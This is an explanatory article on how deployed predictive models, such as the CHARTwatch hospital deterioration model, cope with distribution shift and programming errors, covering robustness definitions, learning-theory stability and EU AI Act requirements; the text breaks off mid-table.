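# Stability and robustness of deployed predictive models under unfamiliar inputs and programming errors

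## How a predictive model is built, tested and put to use

A predictive model is a program that maps an input, such as a patient's record, to a prediction, such as the chance that the patient will need intensive care within a day. Hospitals use such models to rank patients by risk, and health agencies use them to forecast epidemics. A large language model is also a predictive model, since it predicts the next piece of a text. Developers usually test a model before release on data they have set aside, but Kästner (2025) observes in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production* that accuracy is often much lower in use than in testing. The study of stability and robustness concerns, roughly, whether a model keeps working when conditions differ from those in which it was developed.

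A predictive model can run into trouble when an input is unlike the development data or when someone has made a mistake in the code around the model. Both problems can occur in the pipeline, which is all the code and data that produce and run a model, from collection and preparation to training and serving. Serving means running the trained model on live inputs for its users.

One well-documented case is CHARTwatch, a model that St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto began using in autumn 2020. It warns staff when a patient on the general internal medicine ward is likely to deteriorate, meaning die in hospital or need a transfer to intensive care. The ward has 78 beds and takes about 4,000 admissions a year. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022) describe how they built the model and what they had to change along the way in *From compute to care*.

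### Collecting the data

The Toronto team took patient records from the hospital's data warehouse, a database for analysis rather than daily care. The records covered completed stays on the ward from April 2011 to December 2019, and the team used age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs. Before the model learns anything, people decide which patients count, which measurements to include and what "deteriorate" means. For training, the team counted deaths, intensive-care transfers, and moves to palliative care or to a four-bed unit for sicker patients as deterioration. They judged the finished model mainly on deaths and intensive-care transfers. The developers of eCARTv5, a similar model for American hospitals, chose 97 inputs and defined deterioration as death or intensive-care transfer within 24 hours (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation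 of eCARTv5*).

Laboratory results and vital signs are structured input. Every value sits in a named field with a known unit, as in this invented extract:

| Time | Temperature (°C) | Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | Breaths per minute | Haemoglobin (g/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 37.4 | 118 | 22 | 104 |
| 08:00 | 37.9 | 109 | 26 | not measured |

A nurse's note on the same patient might read: "More confused since lunch, wife says not himself. MS given 0200. Denies SOB." This is unstructured input, which has no fixed fields or format. Speech and images are other examples. No column records the patient's confusion, and another nurse would word it differently. "SOB" means shortness of breath, and "denies" negates it. "MS" is harder to interpret, and *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* gives three meanings for it: morphine sulfate, multiple sclerosis and mass spectrometry.

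Before a model can use a clinical note, developers must write or choose a method for turning it into numbers. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, used a program that finds medical terms in notes and replaces each with a code, so that "headache" becomes C0018681. This produced 31,418 distinct codes. Because computer memory was limited, they gave the model only the latest 360 at each point in a patient's stay.

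The codes hardly improved the model's performance as measured by the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen case that ended in deterioration higher than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Kotula and colleagues' best model with notes reached 0.870, the same as the model with 55 structured inputs alone. Early versions of CHARTwatch also used nurses' notes, but the team removed the notes after trouble with a database connection and saw no effect on performance.

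Free text can improve a model's predictions. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* describes a model that uses the short messages hospital staff send one another. On its own, the model performed only modestly compared with the Epic Deterioration Index, an existing warning score, but combining the two worked better than using either alone. Nurses can notice agitation or difficulty speaking before any instrument registers a change. How much these observations add to the model's predictions depends on how the text is converted into numbers and whether the vital signs already reflect them.

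### Preparing it

Raw hospital data contain impossible values. The highest body temperature in CHARTwatch's training records was 6,932 °C, and the highest breathing rate was 20,147 a minute. The team's rule was to trim every measurement at the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, then rescale it to run from 0 to 1. For temperature the limits were 34.8 and 38.3 °C, so a reading of 36.9 becomes 0.6. If trimming means pulling a value back to the nearest limit, anything above 38.3 becomes 1, whether it is a typing error or a real fever of 40. Churpek and colleagues instead treated impossible values as missing.

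The Toronto team then cut each stay into six-hour windows and averaged repeated measurements within a window. They filled in a missing value with the patient's last one, or with the mean if there was no earlier value. They also added inputs for whether staff had taken a measurement in that window and how long ago the previous one was. Such details matter because doctors do not order tests at random. Churpek and colleagues point out that doctors tend to order blood gas and lactate tests only for patients who are already getting worse, so eCARTv5 carries those results forward for 24 hours at most. Preparation can also add many inputs. A model in Bern that predicts circulatory failure expands 25 clinical variables to almost 600, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025).

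People write all of this code by hand, but the percentiles and means it uses come from the training data and must be deployed with the model.

### Training

Training sets the model's parameters. CHARTwatch has two layers. One turns the prepared inputs into a score for each six-hour window. The other is a logistic regression, a standard formula for probabilities, whose inputs include the current score, the score at the start of the stay and the change between windows. With inputs x₁ to xₖ, a logistic regression computes

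s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ, and then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where p is the predicted probability. People chose the formula and the inputs. The numbers b₀ to bₖ are parameters, and the computer finds them.

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was, to find the model's parameters. The usual loss for logistic regression is cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) if the patient deteriorated and −ln(1 − p) if not, where p is the predicted probability of deterioration. For a patient who deteriorated, a prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, while a prediction of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the past records, often by starting from initial values and making many small adjustments that each reduce it. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, minimised cross-entropy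 to train a University of Michigan model that predicts a hospital-acquired gut infection from 8,070 yes-or-no inputs.

Parameters differ between models. eCARTv5 consists of decision trees, and training determines which input each branch tests and the value at which it splits. Of the 97 inputs the developers supplied, the highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours became the most important through training. People still set the training program's options, known as hyperparameters, such as how deep a tree may grow. The lecture slides *Model Correctness and Accuracy* compare hyperparameters to compiler settings, which affect the resulting program but are not part of it.

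Chance also affects how a model turns out. Ötles and colleagues picked three days at random from each hospital stay, so that long stays would not dominate. Neural networks start from random parameters and go through the data in random order. The random seed is a number that fixes such choices so that others can repeat them. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* reports training a model for brain scans with three seeds, using the same design and division of the data each time. Two runs classified 52% and 53% of the test cases correctly, and the other classified 29% correctly. In a case like this, a seed chosen for no medical reason determines how accurate the hospital's model is.

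Learned parameters are not always better than parameters that people choose. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is simple enough for staff to calculate without a computer. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. A version of eCART, an AI score, performed best, but NEWS performed better than the other two AI scores, including the Epic index.

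### The held-out test

A model with enough freedom can memorise its training records, so a low loss on those records is weak evidence that it will predict well for new patients. Developers therefore run a held-out test on data from the same source that they kept out of training. They normally also set aside a validation set for comparing candidate models and choosing settings. Because those choices fit the model slightly to the validation data, the test set should stay untouched until the end.

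The Toronto team split their data by calendar date so that the test would resemble actual use, in which a model fitted on past data predicts later events. They used the validation data to choose the score above which a patient counts as "high risk". Clinicians had said they would accept two false alerts for every true one, or one in three correct, and the team set a slightly higher target of 40% correct. The test data came from January to May 2020, when CHARTwatch was already running on live records but sent no alerts to the ward, a stage hospitals call silent deployment.

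The AUC was 0.79 in the test and 0.76 over the first 19 months of real use. Of the patients who triggered an alert, 31% went on to deteriorate in the test and 27% in use, by the broader definition of deterioration that the team had used to set the threshold. However, the AUC for deterioration within the next 48 hours rose from 0.63 to 0.75, so five months of data from one ward probably gave only a rough estimate. Alerts can also change the outcome, and an alert counts as false if a nurse acts on it and the patient recovers.

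If the records in a held-out test and the future records are independent draws from the same source, the average loss on the test estimates the average future loss, and the estimate improves as the test set grows. *Machine Learning in Production* notes that developers often leave this assumption about the source unstated. When the data in use differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift, a larger test set from the old source does not help. Performance can vary even from one hospital to another. The AUC of eCARTv5 ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 across three health systems that had no part in its training. Large language models are trained on such a wide range of text that it is hard even to say which inputs fall outside the source.

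### Serving

Once CHARTwatch is deployed, a script runs it every hour. The script fetches the list of patients on the ward and their latest measurements, repeats the preparation steps, computes the scores and sorts patients into high, medium and low risk. It sends high-risk results to the doctors' and charge nurse's phones, then sends no more alerts about that patient for 48 hours. If a data extract fails, the script can use one up to three hours old. All these rules are handwritten, and the learned parameters are used only to compute the scores.

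Live data often reach a model by a different route from the training data. In Michigan, records took between a day and a week to arrive in the research warehouse, too slow for daily predictions, so the team built a faster route with a delay of under eight hours. Ötles and colleagues ran the model on live data for a year, and later pulled the same patients' records from the warehouse and ran it again. On the warehouse data the AUC was 0.783; on the live data it was 0.767. The year before, it had been 0.778 on warehouse data. The fall from 0.778 to 0.767 therefore splits into two parts:

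0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016.

The change of year slightly improved the model's ranking of patients, and the change of route worsened it. These differences are small enough to be chance, though Churpek and colleagues also found that live scores ranked patients slightly worse across 162,335 hospital stays (0.817, against 0.825 for scores recomputed afterwards). They suggest that staff had since corrected some values and backdated some vital signs. At Michigan, however, the change of year affected the accuracy of the probabilities more than the change of route did.

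### Where trouble enters

Unfamiliar inputs reach a model through its live data. While CHARTwatch was running silently, the hospital replaced its test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, with a more sensitive one that reported values on a different scale. The values in the troponin field no longer meant what they had in the training records, even though patients' hearts had not changed. The COVID-19 pandemic then brought a new disease, moved patients to other units and led to new care teams.

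A programming mistake can enter at any stage where people write code. For example, the hourly script might recalculate the 1st and 99th percentiles from the patients now on the ward instead of reusing those from training. The same temperature would then be converted to a different number from one day to the next. This is a silent error, one that gives wrong results without a crash or an error message, and the scores would still look plausible.

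Fixing a problem with unfamiliar inputs can introduce a programming error. The Toronto team rewrote its preparation code to rescale values from the new troponin test, and a wrong scaling factor would have made the input wrong again. The Bern hospital similarly had to revise the mapping between its records and the model's inputs when it moved to a new data system in 2024.

### A program without a specification

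Ordinary code has a specification, a statement of what it should do, even if only in the programmer's head. *Machine Learning in Production* gives the example of a function that returns the next calendar date. Every valid date has one right answer, and any wrong answer is a bug. Much of CHARTwatch's handwritten code is similar. For example, it must convert a temperature of 36.9 °C to 0.6.

The learned part of the pipeline has no specification to check its scores against. Nobody wrote down what score a 70-year-old with a fast pulse and falling blood pressure should receive, and if anyone had known the rule, there would have been little reason to learn it from data. During CHARTwatch's first 19 months of use, 1.6% of the patients who died or went to intensive care had never risen above "low risk". Those predictions were wrong, but developers expect some misses even from a model that works as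 intended, so they cannot tell from a miss alone whether anything in the pipeline is broken.

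## What stability and robustness mean

A single error, such as one missed patient, is weak evidence about a model, so definitions of stability and robustness consider how much one thing changes when another does. Researchers differ over what those two things are and often leave them unstated. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) note that three influential machine-learning textbooks do not list robustness in their indexes, and propose a definition general enough to cover most uses of the word.

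### A definition with four parts

In everyday speech a coffee machine is robust if it generally works. Freiesleben and Grote think this too loose for a model, because it leaves open what may vary. Their definition has four parts:

- The target is the thing that should stay the same.
- The modifier is the thing that changes.
- The domain is the range of changes that count.
- The tolerance is how far the target may move.

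The target is robust to the modifier if no change in the domain moves the target further than the tolerance. In symbols,

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where T is the target, M the modifier, D the domain and α the tolerance, and d measures the distance between two values of the target. The "do" comes from research on causation. It means that someone sets M to the value m, rather than waiting to observe it there. The difference matters in a hospital. Patients with a lactate result tend to be sicker than patients without one, so a comparison of the two groups mixes up the test and the illness. Deleting the lactate value from one patient's record and running the model again isolates the effect of the missing value.

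Stability is a matter of degree, but robustness in this sense is a yes-or-no property once someone has fixed the domain and the tolerance. If even one change in the domain breaches the tolerance, however rare that change is, the model is not robust. An estimate of uncertainty, by contrast, weights each scenario by how likely it is. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would set it much tighter for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They also see little sense in a domain that includes everything, since a model's performance always drops on some live data.

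### The same question about inputs and about code

Freiesleben and Grote let anything in the pipeline be a target or a modifier, as long as the modifier comes before the target. Their examples concern data, training choices and the setting where people use the model, but the definition fits programming errors equally well.

CHARTwatch rescales temperature so that 34.8 °C becomes 0 and 38.3 °C becomes 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a logistic regression multiplies the rescaled temperature by 2 (an invented weight) and that nothing else about the patient changes. The four parts might then look like this:

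| Part | Inputs as the modifier | Code as the modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The patient's predicted probability of deterioration | The patient's predicted probability of deterioration |
| Modifier | The recorded temperature | The code that rescales the temperature |
| Domain | Readings up to 0.2 °C above or below the true temperature | Limits recalculated from the patients now on the ward, up to 0.7 °C above or below those from training |
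| Tolerance | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A thermometer error of 0.2 °C changes the rescaled temperature by 0.2 / 3.5 = 0.057, which changes the sum s inside the logistic formula by 0.114. A patient whose prediction should be 0.30 gets 0.28 or 0.32. No patient's prediction changes by more than 0.03, so the prediction is robust to thermometer error.

Now suppose the hourly script recalculates the limits on a day when many patients have a fever, and gets 35.5 and 39.0. A temperature of 36.9 °C becomes 0.4 instead of 0.6. The sum s falls by 0.4, and the same patient's prediction drops from 0.30 to 0.22. This drop exceeds the tolerance, so the prediction is not robust to this programming error.

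The answer also depends on the target. The error lowers s by the same 0.4 for every patient between 35.5 and 38.3 °C, so the model still ranks these patients in the same order that hour. The AUC depends only on the ranking, so it would not change, and a team that chose it as the target could call the model robust to this error. But if the hospital sent alerts above 0.25, the error would remove this patient's alert.

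The domain is harder to specify for code than for inputs. A hospital can find out how far off its thermometers usually are, but nobody has a list of all the mistakes a programmer might make. People also want to find and remove programming errors, whereas they mostly have to accept imperfect thermometers. If the target hardly changes when the code is wrong, the error may do little harm, but a test that measures only that target will not reveal it.

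Many machine learning definitions of robustness leave out code. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) describe robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep predicting reliably under specified changes in its input data. This definition includes a tolerance and a stated range of changes, but it covers only changes to inputs. Most of the 28 open-source tools they found test deep learning models against deliberate attacks. A hospital that used such a tool would still need other tests for the code that prepares its data.

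### Invalid inputs and stressful conditions

In software engineering, the standards body ANSI and the engineering association IEEE define robustness as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

For handwritten code, robustness can be defined as working correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. A body temperature of 6,932 °C is an invalid input, and a failed data extract is a stressful condition. Testers can also create such conditions on purpose. The Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University did this to operating systems and made some of them crash completely. A crash is at least noticeable, but a predictive model that receives nonsense will often return an ordinary-looking score, so there is little reassurance in seeing it keep running.

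The definition is harder to apply to the learned part of a pipeline, which has no specification that defines "correctly". Many inputs that cause trouble are also valid. When the Toronto hospital changed its troponin test, each new value was a valid laboratory result in the right field. Similarly, the record of a patient with COVID-19 in spring 2020 was valid and contained plausible numbers.

### Stability of the training procedure

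In learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from data, stability usually describes the training procedure rather than the finished model. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, ask how much difference one training record makes. Let S be a training set of m records, and let A(S) be the model that a procedure A produces from it. Let S∖i be the same set without record i, and let ℓ(A(S), z) be the model's loss on some record z. The procedure has uniform stability β if

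|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β for every S, every i and every z.

This fits the four-part form. The target is the loss on a record, the modifier is the training set, the domain is the removal of any one record, and the tolerance is β.

When β is small, leaving out a record hardly changes the model, so memorising that record cannot have helped much. The training loss is then close to a fair estimate of the loss on new records.

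Bousquet and Elisseeff turn this into an inequality in two steps. Swapping one training record for another amounts to removing one and adding one, which changes the loss on any record by at most 2β. From this they show that the loss on new records exceeds the training loss by at most 2β on average. In any particular training set, chance can make the gap larger. But swapping one record changes the gap by at most 4β + M/m, where M is the largest possible loss, and a quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent records rarely strays far from its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

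R ≤ R_emp + 2β + (4mβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where R is the expected loss on new records and R_emp is the average loss on the training records.

With 10,000 training records, a maximum loss of 1 and 95% confidence, a β of 0.0001 means that the loss on new records exceeds the training loss by at most 0.061. A β of 0.01 raises that limit to 4.9, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1. The inequality is informative only when β shrinks about as fast as 1/m. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that it does for a large family of regularised methods. These methods add a penalty for complexity to the training loss, and a heavier penalty makes β smaller. Procedures that only minimise the training error are not stable in this sense.

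The inequality does not cover new kinds of data, because its proof assumes, as a held-out test does, that past and future records are independent draws from one source. It no longer applies once a hospital changes its troponin test, however small β is. A small β also does not mean that predictions change smoothly with a patient's measurements. A procedure that ignored its training data and always returned the same jagged formula would have a β of zero. Bousquet and Elisseeff consider only deterministic training, so their result does not cover variation between random seeds either.

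### The analyst's own choices

*Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) uses "stability" to mean that a result holds up under any appropriate change to the data or the model. This includes changes to the choices people make, such as how to pose the question, which data to collect and how to clean them. A change is appropriate if knowledge of the subject and of how the data arose can justify it. Yu and Kumbier note that robustness in statistics has traditionally meant good performance across a range of distributions, and they intend stability to cover more than that.

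The CHARTwatch team trimmed impossible values, while the eCARTv5 team treated them as missing. Both are defensible choices of this kind. Under Yu's principle, a team would build the model both ways and check whether roughly the same patients are classified as high risk.

Such choices can matter a great deal. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) reports on a graduate class at Berkeley that cleaned data on children with head injuries from 25 emergency departments. The data were meant to identify children at such low risk that they didn't need a CT scan. The records had many gaps. Some entries held the code 92, for "not applicable", for instance where the form asked for the location of an injury the child did not have. Others were blank, perhaps because busy staff had skipped the question.

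The students handled missing and inconsistent entries in widely different ways, even with guidance from a clinician. Model performance varied about as much across their versions of the data as across random resamples of a single student's version. Resampling is a standard way to estimate how much a result depends on which patients were in the data. A margin of error calculated this way from one cleaned dataset would have omitted a source of uncertainty about as large as the one it included. This was one class and one rather messy dataset, and cleaning may matter less where records are more complete.

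Yu's principle does not extend to programming errors, because nobody would defend an error as an appropriate choice. But an error can look like an appropriate choice in the code. For example, a programmer may choose to fill a missing value with the patient's last value, and a line that mistakenly uses the previous patient's value may differ by a single word.

### Stable but useless, stable but wrong

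A program that gives every patient a risk of 0.08 is robust for any domain and any tolerance, because no change to a patient's record can move its prediction. Freiesleben and Grote call such cases trivial, because the modifier has no effect on the target. A training procedure that always returned this program would have a β of zero, and the inequality from learning theory would hold. The training loss would be a reliable guide to future loss, but both would be bad, and the AUC would be 0.5 at every hospital.

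Bousquet and Elisseeff's theory has a version of this problem. If a prediction is either right or wrong, the loss can only change by 0 or 1, so β must be 0 or 1. A β of 0 means the procedure always returns the same function, and a β of 1 makes the inequality useless. They avoid this by using models that output a number instead of a label, and by giving partial losses to predictions close to the borderline.

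A constant prediction does not guarantee constant accuracy. A program that labels every patient "low risk" is right 95% of the time if 5% of patients deteriorate, and 80% of the time if 20% do.

Yu and Kumbier rule out useless models by requiring predictability as well as stability. A model must also predict held-out data well, which they call a reality check. Freiesleben and Grote similarly say that analyzing robustness is meaningful only for a model that already performs well under training conditions. However, their formal definition omits this requirement, so a program that always returns the same output satisfies it. A claim of robustness is therefore of little use without a report of the model's ordinary performance.

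A model can also be stable when its output should change. If a patient's breathing rate rises from 16 to 30 breaths a minute overnight and the risk score stays the same, the score is stable but wrong. The domain should contain only changes that leave the right answer the same, so it should exclude this one.

The data do not always show whether an unusual value is real or an error. Trimming a temperature of 40 °C to an upper limit is helpful if the 40 is a typing error but harmful if the patient has a fever. Raising the limit would let through more real fevers, but also more typing errors. A second reading an hour later would probably distinguish the two better than any choice of limit.

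Freiesleben and Grote give an example in which stability counts against a method. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its prediction. Researchers found that the maps depended little on the specifics of the model, so they can hardly explain why a particular model made its prediction.

### Is robustness just generalization?

One could reasonably argue that the word "robustness" is unnecessary, because machine learning already uses "generalization" to mean doing well on data that a model has not seen. For example, a model that works in a new hospital has generalized.

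Freiesleben and Grote say that generalization usually means a low loss on new data from the same distribution as the training data, which a held-out test estimates. They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a model can generalize in this sense and still fail when conditions change. One could still use "generalization" for both by extending it to new distributions, and many researchers already speak of "out-of-distribution generalization".

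Freiesleben and Grote have three objections to that term. It does not specify which new distribution, how large a drop in performance is acceptable, or whether the model must also do well on familiar data. It covers only performance, while one may also want to know whether individual predictions or explanations remain stable. And it does not involve causes, whereas a claim of robustness identifies what changed and so gives developers some idea of what to fix.

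The complaint that "out-of-distribution generalization" is vague is the least convincing of these. Specifying a hospital and an acceptable drop in AUC makes the term as precise as "robustness" with performance as the target. In that common case, the two terms mean nearly the same thing. Yu and Kumbier largely avoid both terms and recommend test data from the same conditions as the training data and, where it matters, from different conditions too.

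The point about causes is stronger, because a programming error can give the learned part of the model the same inputs as a ward full of cooler patients. In the earlier example, the faulty script turned a temperature of 36.9 °C into 0.4, which is also what correct code produces from 36.2 °C. The team may need to retrain the model if the patients really are different, but if the code is wrong, they should correct it, because retraining would only fit the model to the error.

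### What EU law requires

The European Union legally requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be robust. These include some medical devices and systems used in hiring and credit assessment. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies "within the system or the environment in which the system operates", particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the present text.

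Providers must take technical and organisational measures to this end, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs influence its later inputs. Article 13 also requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness shown in testing and any known circumstances that could affect it.

The phrase "within the system or the environment" is broad enough to cover both programming errors and unfamiliar inputs. But the article requires only that systems be "as resilient as possible". It sets no domain or tolerance, so a provider cannot tell from it which changes to test or how far performance may fall. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the Act does not specify robustness sufficiently and that detailed standards will have to do so.

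*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) tries to make the article usable by turning it into questions. The questions cover whether the provider has tested the system against external and internal errors, how anyone would detect each kind while the system is running, and faults in third-party systems it depends on. But the paper's examples of internal trouble are rapid repeated queries and unusual use by authorised people, and a provider could deal with both without ever checking its preparation code.

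The 2026 amendments postponed Article 15 without changing its wording. The National Law Review reports that they came into force on 27 July 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the article applies to stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment and credit, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. It applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The 2028 date would probably apply to a model like CHARTwatch if a company sold it in the EU as a medical device. Lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were late.

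A system put on the market or into service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can limit the application of Article 15 where other safety law gives at least equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and requirements this affects.

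## How models respond to unfamiliar and unstructured inputs

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act leaves providers to work out which changes a model should withstand. They can start by asking how live data can differ from training data. For structured inputs, probability theory gives a short list of possibilities. Free text and images are harder to describe this way, so researchers mostly alter the inputs and observe how the model responds.

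### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for a model's inputs, such as a patient's age and vital signs, and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, and P(Y) how common each outcome is. P(Y | X) is the chance of an outcome given the inputs. The distribution of inputs and outcomes together can be written in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

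Researchers name the main kinds of distribution shift after the factor that changes:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same.
- In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes.

As an example of covariate shift, suppose a model correctly predicts whether a patient will deteriorate for 95% of patients under 65 and 80% of older patients. On a ward where 70% of patients are under 65, it is right 90.5% of the time. If a nursing home opens nearby and the share under 65 falls to 30%, accuracy drops to 84.5%. Patients of a given age and condition are no more likely to deteriorate than before, but the ward now has more older patients, for whom the model was already less accurate.

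COVID-19 probably caused concept shift at many hospitals. If more of the patients with a breathing rate of 24 had the disease in spring 2020, that rate was a worse sign than it had been a year earlier. The Toronto hospital's new troponin test changed both P(X) and P(Y | X), because the numbers and their meaning changed.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

Label shift can make a model's alarms unreliable without changing the measures that developers usually report. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity raises an alarm for 90% of people with a disease and raises none for 90% of people without it. The table shows the test's results for 1,000 people when the disease is common and when it is rare.

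| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180 / 260 = 69% | 18 / 116 = 16% |

The test classifies 90% of people correctly in both columns, and its AUC stays the same because P(X | Y) has not changed. But five out of six alarms are now false, so a nurse who answers them would notice a large difference.

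The arithmetic is easier with odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At 20% prevalence, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. At 2% prevalence, they rise from 0.0204 to 0.184, a probability of 16%.

This also gives a way to correct a model that outputs probabilities. The team multiplies the odds of each prediction by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, here 0.0204 / 0.25 = 0.082, so a predicted probability of 0.30 becomes 0.034. The correction is valid only if sick people still look as they did in the training data. If a hospital moves a test from its wards to a screening programme, the disease will be rarer and often milder, so the test's sensitivity may no longer be 90%.

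Label shift and concept shift can overlap. The chance of disease given an alarm fell from 69% to 16%, so P(Y | X) changed too. Which term a team uses depends on which factorization of P(X, Y) is more stable, P(Y)P(X | Y) or P(X)P(Y | X). When a disease causes the measurements, as an infection causes a fever, P(X | Y) is often the better candidate for a stable component.

### Dividing up a fall in performance

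Real shifts usually change both a model's inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide the drop in a model's performance between these two causes. Their running example is a model that predicts whether a person has a job. It was trained on census data from West Virginia, where it is right 70% of the time, but it is right only 61% of the time in Maryland.

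The difficulty is that one can compare the relation in two places only for people who occur in both. If Maryland has a type of worker that West Virginia lacks, no data show how that worker would have fared in West Virginia. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both places. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on people with inputs x in the training setting, and R_Q(x) the same in use. Then

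E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]),

where E_S means the average over the shared distribution, and likewise for P and Q. The intermediate quantities cancel, so the equation always holds.

An invented example with two hospitals and three age groups shows how it works:

| Age | Share of patients, old hospital | Share of patients, new hospital | Error rate, old hospital | Error rate, new hospital |
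|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60% | 0% | 5% | none seen |
| 50 to 79 | 40% | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| 80 and over | 0% | 60% | none seen | 30% |

The overall error rate is 9% in the old hospital and 26% in the new one, a rise of 17 points. Only patients aged 50 to 79 occur in both hospitals, so they form the shared distribution. Moving from the old hospital's mix to this group raises the error from 9% to 15%, or 6 points, because it excludes patients under 50, whose outcomes are easier to predict. Within the shared group, the error rises from 15% in the old hospital to 20% in the new one, so a changed relation between inputs and outcomes accounts for 5 points. Adding the new hospital's patients over 80 raises the error from 20% to 26%, another 6 points.

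Real data has too many combinations of inputs to list in a table, so Cai and colleagues train a second model to predict whether a record comes from the training data or the new setting. Records it cannot classify confidently count as shared and get more weight. In their preferred version, the weight of inputs x in the shared distribution is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities of x in the training data and the new setting.

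Each part of the drop in performance suggests a different fix. If the new place just has more of the difficult cases already in the training data, the team can retrain with extra weight on them. If it has people whom the training data barely covered, the team needs data about them. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the fix is harder because old records may be misleading, and the team may have to gather many new outcomes or find an additional input that explains the difference.

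Cai and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two parts due to changed inputs is somewhat arbitrary. *Why Did the Model Fail?* instead treats the division as a cooperative game, using the mathematics of sharing a joint result among those who produced it. Neither method can identify why the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. For example, a script that rescales temperatures wrongly would also show up as concept shift.

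In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues used tables of census and traffic data to separate accuracy lost to changed inputs from accuracy lost to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of the pairs, the changed relation caused more than half of the fall (their introduction gives 80%). An income model moved from California to Puerto Rico lost 10.3 points, 89% of it because the relation changed. Changed inputs dominated when the team artificially made one group of Californians younger than the other, and they mattered more in a comparison of 2010 with 2017.

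Liu and colleagues think the relation between inputs and outcome usually changes because relevant inputs are missing. Two people with the same age, education and occupation can earn very different amounts in California and Puerto Rico, and the table has no column for the local economy. The result may not carry over to hospital records, where vital signs measure the patient's condition fairly directly. It is a reason for caution with methods that only reweight old data, since these assume the relation hasn't changed.

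### Images

Liu and colleagues expect concept shift to be less common for images and text, because a photograph of a dog usually contains everything needed to recognise it. So most research on images has altered the pictures without changing their labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich established this approach in 2019 with a corrupted copy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths, and measured how far accuracy fell.

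Artificial fog is easy to control but may not resemble the conditions in which a model is used. WILDS, a benchmark from 2021, instead collects shifts that occurred naturally, such as those between hospitals that prepare tissue slides differently. Other researchers gathered a new test set for ImageNet by repeating its original procedure. WILDS has also been used to test proposed remedies, with disappointing results. Using its satellite images, Cai and colleagues tested a popular method for making a model insensitive to the differences between settings, and it did no better than ordinary training.

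Researchers still use corruption tests on models that take both images and text. In *Perceive and Calibrate*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave medical scans the kinds of defects that real equipment produces, such as the streaks that appear in sparse-view CT, where the scanner takes fewer X-ray views to reduce radiation. They also added typing errors to the accompanying questions. The figures below are for questions with a fixed set of answers.

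| Model | Original accuracy | With sparse-view CT | With typing errors |
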